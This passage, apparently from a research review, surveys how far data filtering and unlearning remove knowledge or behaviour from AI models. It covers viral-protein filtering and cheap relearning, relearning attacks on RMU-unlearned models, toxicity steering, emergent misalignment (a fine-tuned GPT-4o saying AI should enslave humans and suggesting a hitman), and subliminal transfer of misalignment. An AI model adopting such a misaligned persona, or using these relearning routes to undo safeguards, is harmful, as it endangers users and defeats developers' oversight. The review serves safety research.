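A rise of 0.173 in loss means the filtered model typically gave the correct amino acid a probability about 16 per cent lower than the unfiltered model. The drops in rank correlation are statistically significant only for the two largest models. On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by at most 0.008 at any model size, and the rank correlation by less than 0.009.

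The filtered models did improve on viruses as they grew. From the smallest model to the largest, the rank correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models therefore kept

0.071 / 0.196 ≈ 36 per cent

of the gain from scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 60 per cent. For non-viral proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 either way, and the filtered models kept 99 per cent of the gain. Larger models thus learned something about viruses from other proteins, but much more slowly than they would have learned it from viruses. This is the pattern that Rathi and Radford found in language models, now confirmed against laboratory measurements.

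The larger models probably learned some of their information about viruses from non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones. The broadest filter also removed 1.9 million of these proteins. Removing them barely changed the smallest model's loss on viruses but raised the largest model's by another 0.086, for a total rise of about 0.26.

In the models with 650 million parameters, the difference in viral loss between the broadest filter and no filter grew with training, from 0.058 after a sixth of the training to 0.147 at the end. During the last third, viral loss fell by 0.037 in the unfiltered model and by 0.010 in the filtered one. Maiwald and colleagues trained their models for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2, so they expect that longer training would increase the effect of filtering.

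In the two largest model sizes, filtering harmed predictions of viral fitness (how well a mutated protein does its job) more than predictions of stability (whether it holds its shape). One plausible reason is that the physics of folding is the same in every organism, while the job a viral protein does may have no close counterpart outside viruses. However, the comparison uses only a handful of stability experiments, which covered different proteins from the fitness experiments.

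The team also trained the largest models further on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. On viral proteins, the filtered model's rank correlation rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of its original gap with the unfiltered model. This is the study's best evidence that a model can use related data to make up for missing data. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two shrank only from 0.116 to 0.091.

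### Which viruses the models lost

The results differed greatly between families of viruses. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, the retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for about 77.5 per cent of the total rise in loss in the largest model trained without viruses. The next family accounted for less than 7 per cent.

Mutation scores followed a similar pattern. The rank correlation for retroviruses fell by an average of 0.342 over six sets of measurements, which together account for just over half of the total drop across all 31 viral sets. The correlation fell by 0.294 for the family that includes dengue and Zika, but this could be chance because there were only three sets. It fell by only 0.018 for the influenza family, over nine sets.

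The main reason seems to be that the unfiltered models were unusually good at retroviruses. The largest had a loss of 1.05 on them, compared with 1.64 on the next best family. Across all families, the better the unfiltered model was, the more the filter tended to hurt its predictions. A small drop, as with influenza, may therefore mean that the unfiltered model had little ability to lose. ESM-2 models are also worse at viral proteins than some other protein models, so the same filter might remove more ability from a stronger model.

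Narrower filters also test whether a model can compensate for missing data. In the models with 650 million parameters, removing only the virus families that infect humans or other eukaryotes mostly harmed predictions for those families and left predictions for other viruses largely unaffected. Training on the remaining viruses was not enough to prevent the loss.

A narrow filter is surprisingly effective. Removing the viral families that infect humans, which made up 0.11 per cent of the data, raised the average loss on viral sequences by 0.102. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences but raised the loss by only 1.6 times as much.

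### A small gain on other proteins

One result does fit the idea that withholding a subject improves neighbouring ones. When trained without viral data, the model with 650 million parameters gained 0.73 percentage points in contact precision on non-viral proteins, and the model with 3 billion gained 0.60. The smallest model improved too. For a protein of 300 amino acids, each of the two larger gains amounts to about two more correct predictions out of 300.

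Chance differences between the test proteins are very unlikely to explain the improvement, since it was consistent across 1,403 of them. But the team trained only one model of each kind, and their statistical tests do not account for chance differences between training runs. For the models with 650 million parameters, the change in precision on non-viral proteins ranged from a loss of 0.57 points to a gain of 0.73, depending on the filter. If removing viruses reliably helped with other proteins, all four filters should have raised the score.

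The other tests do not show a comparable gain. Rank correlation for non-viral mutations was essentially unchanged. On a much larger set of non-viral sequences, the 650-million-parameter model trained without viruses had a slightly lower loss, by at most 0.003. ESM3-open, which is between the two improved models in size, was slightly worse at predicting structures when trained on filtered data.

Maiwald and colleagues report the gain but don't explain it, so any explanation is conjecture. One possibility is extra training on the remaining proteins, but removing 0.88 per cent of the data allows only about 0.9 per cent more of it. Another is that a model trained without viruses can use all its parameters for other proteins. This would presumably help small models most, since they have the fewest parameters, but the team reports no gain at 35 or 150 million parameters.

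A further result makes both explanations less likely. When the team trained the filtered 650-million-parameter models on viral proteins alone, contact precision on non-viral proteins rose again, by 0.21 to 0.44 points. If the absence of viruses had caused the first gain, adding them back should have reversed it. The test may instead be sensitive to small changes in how a model arranges its attention weights, since the team fitted the formula that converts those weights into predicted contacts to just 20 proteins. In that case, the contacts became slightly easier to extract from the model, though the model contained no more information about them. Several training runs with different random seeds would help settle the question.

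### The cost of relearning

Further training on the withheld proteins undid the effects of filtering. Restoring the largest model's loss on viruses cost the most. It took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, or between 47 and 79 dollars at 4 dollars an hour. At the same rate, restoring the model with 650 million parameters cost about 15 dollars, and restoring the two smallest cost about 13 cents at most. Restoring the largest model's average mutation scores cost between 16 and 23 dollars.

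These figures exclude the costs of skilled labour and of finding the data. Maiwald and colleagues think the second omission is reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are already public. They did not release their models, the withheld data or the code for this further training.

The recovery was close to complete. Across 45 sets of viral measurements, each retrained model scored more than 0.05 below its unfiltered counterpart on at most two, though the largest single shortfall was 0.136. Recovery took little training partly because viral proteins were only a small part of the unfiltered models' data. If viral proteins are of average length, they made up about 2.8 billion of the 315 billion training tokens, and recovery took less than half of that 2.8 billion. A filtered model has already learned the general patterns of proteins, so it only has to learn this small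 viral portion.

Larger models learned faster from each step of further training, but they also had a larger gap to close. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that larger models need a larger share of their original training to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford found the opposite in language models. The evidence from protein models is clearer for the smaller ones than for the largest. The largest uses about four times as much compute per token as the next largest, which could account for all of the extra compute it needed to recover.

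Relearning slightly harmed the models' other abilities. At 650 million parameters, the loss on non-viral proteins had risen by 0.011 to 0.026 by the time the model recovered on viruses. This rise was larger than the change in non-viral loss from filtering, but far smaller than the 0.36 to 0.44 drop in loss needed to recover on the worst-affected viruses.

Maiwald and colleagues therefore conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the most sensitive data. They see some promise in controlling data, because their models needed sequences from a virus family to predict it well. They also warn that other ways around a filter may take less work than the one they tested. For example, some protein models retrieve related sequences while making a prediction, and could get the missing information that way without further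 training.

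## Removing knowledge from a model that is already trained

Developers who find unwanted knowledge in a finished model can train a new one on filtered data, which is usually too expensive, or try unlearning, which in most cases is a short round of fine-tuning. Unlearning is difficult because a model does not store each subject separately. Its knowledge of a disease, for example, depends on many parameters across many layers, and most of those parameters also serve other subjects. To preserve those subjects, developers can make only small changes to the parameters, which leaves much of what supports the unwanted knowledge in place. Filtering avoids this problem, which probably explains why the filters in *Deep Ignorance* withstood further training better than safeguards added later.

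### Scrambling a subject

RMU, which Glarou and Jaggi compared with DETER, is short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. The makers of the WMDP questions introduced it in 2024. It acts on the model's internal activity, the list of numbers h that a layer computes for each token. The developer collects some text from the forget domain and some general text, then picks a list of random numbers u, as long as h, and a number c that sets its size. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains, fine-tuning pushes the activity on forget-domain text towards c·u and holds the activity on general text close to its original value. Training therefore reduces

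‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(general) − h_original(general)‖²,

where the vertical bars measure the size of a difference and α sets how much the general text counts. Later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal for every passage on the subject, so the model does little better than guess.

A simpler method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget-domain text instead of lowering it. Developers usually combine it with normal training on other text to limit the damage to the model's other abilities.

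### Hidden facts and removed facts

After unlearning, a model may fail a test because the facts are gone or because it still stores them but no longer uses them to answer. Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal strictly in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. By their definition, unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if the model's parameters would look no different in a world where it was founded in 1949.

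Nobody can directly check whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model's parameters, so researchers designed a test around facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They divided the facts into five parts of 157 questions each and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. The retraining supplied no information about the fifth part, so any knowledge of it that reappeared must have survived in the parameters.

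Most of the unlearned knowledge reappeared after retraining. Deeb and Roger tried RMU, gradient ascent combined with normal training, and training on wrong answers, at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5 per cent. Accuracy on facts left out of the retraining was at least 88 per cent of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This ratio slightly exaggerates the recovery, because guessing alone gives 25 per cent accuracy. If the original model scored 60 per cent, for example, the unlearned one would score about 53 per cent, so its margin over guessing would be about four-fifths of the original's.

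They also checked that the retraining did not itself teach the answers. They invented names and birth years that the model had never seen, then retrained it on four of the five parts. It scored at most 31.2 per cent on the fifth, not far above guessing.

Deeb and Roger argue that unlearning had mainly given the model a general tendency not to produce facts of this kind, so training on some of the facts reversed the tendency and brought the others back. Even when they made RMU unlearning so strong that accuracy on other material fell to 25 per cent, retraining restored much of the lost knowledge.

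The invented birthdays were an exception. The team taught them to a model by fine-tuning and then applied the three unlearning methods, two of which kept recovery below 35 per cent. Facts from a brief fine-tuning may be easier to erase than facts from pretraining, so tests that use newly taught facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) reports that even retraining on unrelated data almost completely restored what RMU and another method had suppressed.

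### Why the changes reverse so easily

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied unlearning in a network small enough for its parameters to be interpreted directly. They trained it to recognise logical clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true", and each clause left a visible pattern in the parameters. After they used gradient ascent to remove a clause, the network no longer detected it, but the clause's pattern was almost intact, having shifted by at most 0.002 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated.

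Further training on the other clauses alone restored the removed clause in 46 per cent of runs within 60 passes over the data. With another unlearning method, which subtracts the changes that learning the clause would make, the clause returned in 83 per cent of runs. The parameters retraced their earlier path almost exactly. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the clauses share features, so training that restores these features for one clause restores them for the rest.

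A similar explanation may hold for large models. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B varied mostly along a few main directions common to many passages. Unlearning mainly changed the activity along these directions, and retraining often reversed over 90 per cent of that change. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the share that retraining recovers along a given direction:

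share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−k × variance × steps),

where k is a constant and the variance measures how much activity varies along that direction. By this rule, when a main direction has recovered 95 per cent of its change, a direction with a hundredth of the variance has recovered only 3 per cent.

They therefore designed a method that ignores the main directions when calculating the unlearning loss. They tested it on WMDP questions about computer security, using Deeb and Roger's procedure. Two of the methods in the table start from "MLP breaking", which makes the outputs of some parts of the model as different from the originals as possible. All figures are percentages.

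| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Security questions after unlearning | After retraining on other security facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP breaking, main directions removed from updates and loss | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Retraining brought RMU's score back to 91 per cent of the original margin over guessing, but brought the best new combination back to only 20 per cent. Most of the improvement came from adding an earlier technique that removes the main directions from each parameter update. Without it, RMU with the new method still recovered to 53.9 per cent. A different attack might also recover more, since Deeb and Roger warn that their test could miss facts hidden one by one in separate places.

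### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model's parameters can retain knowledge that its behaviour no longer shows. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random parameters to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

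The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly because it still held much of what the fresh model had to learn. This speed was therefore not a sign that removal had made the model more adaptive.

In practice, developers have no model trained without the unwanted data, so Lee and colleagues also used ordinary unlearned models as teachers for distillation, which trains a new model to match another's outputs. The new model copies the teacher's remaining behavior but not the parameters that hold the suppressed knowledge. The distilled models relearned that knowledge much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Kodama and colleagues saw the same effect in their small network, where training on the other clauses never restored the target clause after distillation without it.

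Distillation costs much more than ordinary unlearning, because the new model starts from nothing. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

new parameters = (1 − m) × unlearned parameters + m × noise.

They then repaired the damaged model by training it to match the undamaged one. With a larger share of noise, the model relearned the removed knowledge more slowly, but the repair took longer. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, and required 60 to 80 per cent as much compute.

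The method worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model. It slowed relearning of the WMDP material but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The team attributes the weaker result to the short repair, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining.

### Pruning the neurons for a concept

Developers can also try to delete a concept by disabling the neurons (individual computing units) that respond to it most. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) did this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They used DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned to find names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names and disabled the top half. The model's F1 score for all kinds of names fell from 0.937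 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after retraining for two passes through the training data.

The concept had partly moved out of the last layer, whose share of the neurons most responsive to place names fell from 22 to 9 per cent, while a middle layer's share rose from 14 to 20 per cent. One neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus". Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons already representing something similar take over most readily, but caution that this link is not firmly established.

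This is real adaptation, but the retraining data included labelled place names. The model relearned the task from these labels, with a large part of its network still working, rather than reconstructing the concept from other material.

Another model, DistilGPT2, fell from a score of 0.434 to 0.385 after pruning, then rose to 0.507 after eight passes of retraining. But the original had trained on the task for only three passes, and Lo and colleagues did not compare the pruned model with an unpruned one given the same extra training, which could explain the whole gain. When they disabled neurons at random instead, DistilGPT2 also ended slightly above its starting score. None of the unlearned or distilled models in the other studies showed a gain in general ability.

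### Compensation without any training

A model can compensate for some of the effect of a disabled layer at once, with no change to its parameters. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on simple facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from a different prompt. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers measured the score the model gave its original answer before scores were converted to probabilities. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, later layers made up about 70 per cent of the lost score, so disabling a layer that normally contributed 1 point lowered the final score by only about 0.3.

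A later attention layer provided part of the compensation by contributing more than usual. The rest came from layers that normally lower the leading answer's score but lowered it less this time.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour in several families of models when they disabled single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. In isolated cases it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct token scored higher with the head disabled. On average, disabling a repaired head still lowered the score.

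Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of the repair to normalisation, a step that divides a layer's total activity by its overall size. Disabling a head tends to shrink the total, so this part of the repair is a side effect of dividing by a smaller number, which leaves everything else slightly larger.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers an explanation for much of the remainder. Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they varied its strength from 1 (normal) through 0 to −1 (reversed) and measured what 81 later units contributed to the right answer. A spare part that switched on after damage would do nothing until the signal was weak enough. But for 68 of the units the contribution followed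 a straight line:

contribution = own part + g × signal strength,

where g is a fixed number for each unit. For 52 of them g was negative. Suppose a unit's own part is 1 and its g is −3. In the intact model it contributes −2, working against the right answer. With the signal at zero, it contributes 1. The final score has recovered 3 points, though the unit has only continued to follow the same rule.

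Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate for other models and text. They chose units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of opposing units may differ elsewhere. But they found the same pattern on a different task in GPT-2 Small, in seven of the ten attention heads they could test.

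Parts of a network also commonly oppose each other in normal use, when nothing has been disabled. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's output in five of the seven model families they examined. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. In one model whose training they could follow, the pattern was absent after 5 per cent of pretraining, had appeared by 21 per cent, and then grew stronger.

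## Withholding toxic text and examples of unwanted behaviour

Developers also filter training data to change how a model behaves. They remove insults and slurs from pretraining text and drop fine-tuning examples in which an assistant deceives the user or gives harmful advice. Filtering is less obviously effective for behaviour than for knowledge. Removing all text about a virus deprives a model of facts it would need to discuss the virus, but a model trained without insults or bad advice can still compose them from ordinary words that no filter would remove.

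### What toxic text teaches

Many developers filter toxic text out of pretraining data because a model trained on fewer insults should produce fewer. But in 2023 Longpre and colleagues found that this filtering made models worse at recognising toxic text and at answering questions on most subjects, according to the summary in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

Li and colleagues tested whether toxic text in pretraining could make the finished model less toxic. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on cleaned web pages from the C4 dataset mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5 percentage points, training each version twice with different seeds.

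The models' own writing became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose to 20 per cent. More 4chan text also made them steadily better at recognising toxic statements, and a moderate amount raised their scores on MMLU, the general multiple-choice exam. The MMLU gain is hard to interpret because the team added the 4chan posts to a fixed amount of clean text, which raised the total from 20.1 to as much as 25.7 billion tokens. An equal amount of extra clean text might have helped as much or more.

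The team then tried to suppress the toxicity, mainly by steering the models' internal activity while they generated text. For each attention head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish toxic from harmless text using only that head's output. They picked the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and pushed the activity of those heads away from the toxic direction. Pushing harder removes more toxicity but disrupts the model's other abilities, as shown by a higher loss on ordinary web text.

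The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan text. An automatic tool rated the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100. ToxiGen contains passages about 13 demographic groups for the model to continue, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains sentence openings that tend to draw toxic endings.

| Training text | Treatment | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on web text |
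|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

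Before steering, the model trained on 4chan posts was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it scored lower on ToxiGen than the clean model did with strong steering, and its loss rose much less. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan posts made up 10 per cent of the training data. It rose again at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's.

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength exaggerates the benefit, because strong steering reduced the 4chan model's general ability much more. Comparing them at a similar loss is fairer. At a loss of about 2.85, the 4chan model still did much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but the two were about equal on Real Toxicity Prompts. With lighter steering, the 4chan model did better on both tests.

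Other treatments gave similar results. An instruction to be respectful lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score to 32.1 and the 4chan model's to 29.1. Tuning on pairs of better and worse answers barely changed the clean model's score, which fell to 38.9, but lowered the 4chan model's to 27.5. After ordinary fine-tuning, the two differed by under 2 points. The team also attacked the models with 200 prompts optimised to draw out harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46 per cent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 per cent on the 4chan model. The difference is only 15 prompts, which could be chance.

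### Why a familiar concept is easier to suppress

Li and colleagues explain these results by how the model represents toxicity. A language model has to represent far more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. If v is the direction for a concept, scaled to length 1, they define its entanglement as

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j.

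This measure is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If the direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with the one for strong emotion, for example, pushing the model away from toxicity also flattens its descriptions of grief and joy.

The team tested the idea in a tiny network that had to represent 12 patterns in 4 dimensions. When they gave the network few examples of some patterns, those patterns became more entangled than the rest. As they added examples of those patterns, the entanglement fell towards the other patterns' average of about 0.8.

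Probes trained on the language model with 25 per cent 4chan text were more accurate on average than probes trained on the clean model, by roughly 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. The difference is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with very accurate probes, and steering uses only the best heads.

Withholding toxic text left the model with a poorer grasp of toxicity and made it harder to correct afterwards, whereas token filtering in medicine had made refusal easier to teach.

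The models were very small and were trained on only about 20 billion tokens of clean text, so the best share of toxic text for a modern model could be quite different. Li and colleagues say developers should find the right share by experiment. Their results also don't support adding toxic text to the training data of a model that will receive no further treatment, since that would only make the model more toxic.

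Developers can also keep toxic text and label it. Li and colleagues tried two versions of this method, labelling each passage's toxicity during pretraining and then asking the model for non-toxic text. The labels lowered ToxiGen scores to 22.0 and 19.0, but Real Toxicity Prompts scores stayed close to the untreated clean model's, at 28.3 and 30.1.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow examples

Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand bad examples can change much more than the behaviour they demonstrate. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as one would expect.

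It also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. On a selected set of harmless questions, 20 per cent of its answers were of this kind, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues call this behaviour emergent misalignment. The behaviour was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50 per cent in the newer GPT-4.1.

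Other researchers have produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. Leaving such examples out of fine-tuning therefore also protects the model's behaviour on subjects they don't cover. Filtering them out is difficult, though, because the effect depends on more than the content of the answer. When Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example for teaching, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. They suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply. A filter that checked only the code would treat the two datasets alike, although only one is harmful. A developer could presumably make some bad examples safe by changing the request instead of deleting the answer.

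The fine-tuning data never mentioned enslaving anyone, so the model must have learned to talk that way earlier. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using sparse autoencoders to compare the internal features of four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant, and strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening one such feature by hand could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Adjusting a feature could also return a misaligned model almost to normal.

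Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text that activated these features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and people who do harm. If models learn what a bad character is like from villains in general, trying to make them safer by removing stories about rogue AI from pretraining would leave most of the material in place, while filtering out all villains would remove a large part of literature and history.

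Such stories are apparently not enough to cause the problem by themselves. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on text with a relevant theme does not reliably produce emergent misalignment, and that the form of the answer or the phrasing typical of a language model is also important. The model seems to learn the character in pretraining and adopt it when fine-tuned on an assistant's bad answers.

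A model that had read nothing about modern AI would help separate these influences. The language model in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) comes close because all its pretraining text dates from before 1931, though that text presumably includes many villains. Its chat version is less suitable because it was also trained with feedback from modern AI, which could be the reason if it misbehaved like a modern assistant. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, its makers acknowledge that this feedback inevitably shaped its behaviour, and that a smaller version came out of the training "speaking in listicles".

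### Habits that survived filtering

Most of the habits developers want to change are much milder than these. Rosser and Lee studied seven habits that Olmo 3 appeared to learn from fine-tuning, such as using a lot of bold type, presenting both sides of every question, leaning liberal on politics, and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they tried to find the training examples responsible, remove them, and retrain the model.

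To keep the cost down, they started from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 as it stood after midtraining. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, 1 per cent of the developers' set, and trained only a small number of added parameters. For each habit, they ranked all the examples by how much each seemed to contribute. They tried several ways of ranking:

- A language model read each example and scored it from −5 to 5.
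- A probe measured how closely the model's activity on the example resembled its activity on text that showed the habit.
- Another method compared how fine-tuning had changed the model's activity on the example with how it had changed activity on questions that bring out the habit.
- A gradient-based method estimated how much training on the example had influenced the model's answers.

They then removed the top 10 or 25 per cent of the examples, retrained the model, and asked it 100 questions designed to bring out the habit. For comparison, they removed the same number of examples at random.

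For most habits, removing the training examples most closely tied to the habit worked no better than removing examples at random. The clearest case is the phrase "your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained similar wording, and 1.2 per cent contained the word "feeling", yet removing the 10 per cent most closely tied to the habit did not make the phrase any rarer. After the team deleted every bold marker from the training examples, the retrained model still used bold type in as many answers as before.

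In one case, targeted removal seemed to reduce a habit, using ethical theories such as utilitarianism. But the retrained model also scored like the midtrained model on every other habit, so retraining had probably just failed to make it a proper assistant.

Refusal of harmful requests was an exception. Removing the examples most closely tied to refusal made the model refuse less. Fine-tuning the midtrained model on programming problems alone did not increase refusals, although it did bring out the other habits, with bold type and validation of feelings weaker than the rest. When the team added the refusal-related examples to the programming problems, the refusals came back.

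The ranking methods may have been bad at finding the right examples, so Rosser and Lee tested them on a case with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which produce emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method of removal | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
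| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based estimate | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model's judgement | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0.0% |

Filtering worked very well here. The misalignment disappeared even though the language model missed 163 of the risky examples. The gradient-based method found more of the risky examples than the comparison of activity did but left twice as much misalignment, so the number removed doesn't fully explain the results. Some examples may matter more than others, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

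The control shows that the methods can find examples with a distinct and harmful style when these make up half the data. It is weaker evidence that they can find the source of a mild habit scattered through 25,000 varied examples. The language model's instructions for the feelings habit also told it to ignore each example's topic and look for general patterns such as deference, so it may have overlooked some direct examples. However, the other ranking methods also failed, and the experiment with bold type did not depend on any ranking.

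### Taught habits and elicited habits

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The model may learn the habits during fine-tuning from faint cues spread over nearly all the data, in which case no small set of examples is responsible. Or it may already have them before fine-tuning, as part of an assistant character it learned earlier. Almost any examples of an assistant at work would then bring out the whole character, including parts the examples don't show.

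They lean towards the second explanation. Olmo 3's midtraining data already contained instructions with answers and worked reasoning, including a collection that the developers later reused for fine-tuning. The midtrained model showed many of the habits when it stayed on task. It came closer to the fine-tuned model when the team started its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers, and for some habits the difference vanished. A clear difference remained for bold type, validation of feelings and refusal, the three habits that programming problems alone brought out least.

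This would explain why refusals were easy to filter out, since the midtrained model had not yet learned to refuse. It fits less well with validation of feelings, which filtering did not remove even though another test suggested that fine-tuning had taught this habit too.

The team also repeated part of the work on a version of Olmo 3 that had been pretrained but not midtrained. It needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant, and then showed mostly the same habits. Filtering worked somewhat better on this version, especially for validation of feelings, and training on a narrow set of examples brought out the habits less fully. Both results fit the explanation that midtraining supplied much of the assistant character, but Rosser and Lee say that confirming it would take further work.

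The setup was also only a rough imitation of real fine-tuning. Just 49 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were usable as an assistant's, compared with 98 per cent for the released Olmo 3 model. So many unusable answers make the scores noisy, and with 100 questions per habit the test could easily miss a small effect of filtering. Full fine-tuning on a hundred times as many examples might also teach habits that this short version only brought out where the model already had them.

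This is the clearest case so far of a model showing behaviour its developers had tried to withhold. If Rosser and Lee are right, however, the model had learned the behaviour at an earlier training stage that the filter did not cover, rather than working it out from the remaining examples. To remove such a habit by filtering, a developer would have to start with the midtraining or even the pretraining data.

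### Traits carried by unrelated data

Faint cues spread through the data are also a real possibility, because a trait can pass from one model to another through text that never mentions it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. They found that misalignment can spread the same way.

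In an earlier, similar experiment, Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued number sequences. Its output often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and a model fine-tuned on the sequences became misaligned, particularly when a question resembled the training data in form. A filter could at least look for numbers like 666, whereas a preference for owls leaves nothing that a reader would recognise in a list of numbers.

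The online summary of *Subliminal Learning* reports that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning. It warns that filtering bad behaviour out of the data may therefore not stop a model from learning it.

The main condition is that the teacher and student come from the same or a very similar base model. A rough explanation is that giving the teacher a new preference shifts its parameters slightly, which slightly changes everything it writes. If the student starts from the same parameters, learning to imitate that writing shifts them in much the same direction, so the student picks up the preference too. The same small changes in the text don't push a student with different parameters toward that preference. This fits the distillation experiments of Lee, Foote and colleagues, in which students that started from random parameters picked up little of their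 teachers' suppressed knowledge.

The condition has exceptions. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes a variant that passes between different families of models and uses normal-looking text instead of numbers. It transferred a positive attitude towards subjects such as Catholicism, New York City and Stalin. The original effect, however, is fragile. It depends on the fine-tuning settings, and some traits, such as a tendency to seek wealth, did not transfer in tests.

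Subliminal learning is a form of leakage. The numbers carry a trace of the teacher's parameters, and the student picks up the preference for owls because training copies part of that trace, rather than through any inference about the teacher. The risk is greatest when a developer trains a model on text written by a close relative of that model, even if every example has passed a filter. Researchers have also passed on a trait through text the teacher did not write, by using the teacher to select which examples to keep from an ordinary fine-tuning dataset.

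### When the effect of an example depends on the others

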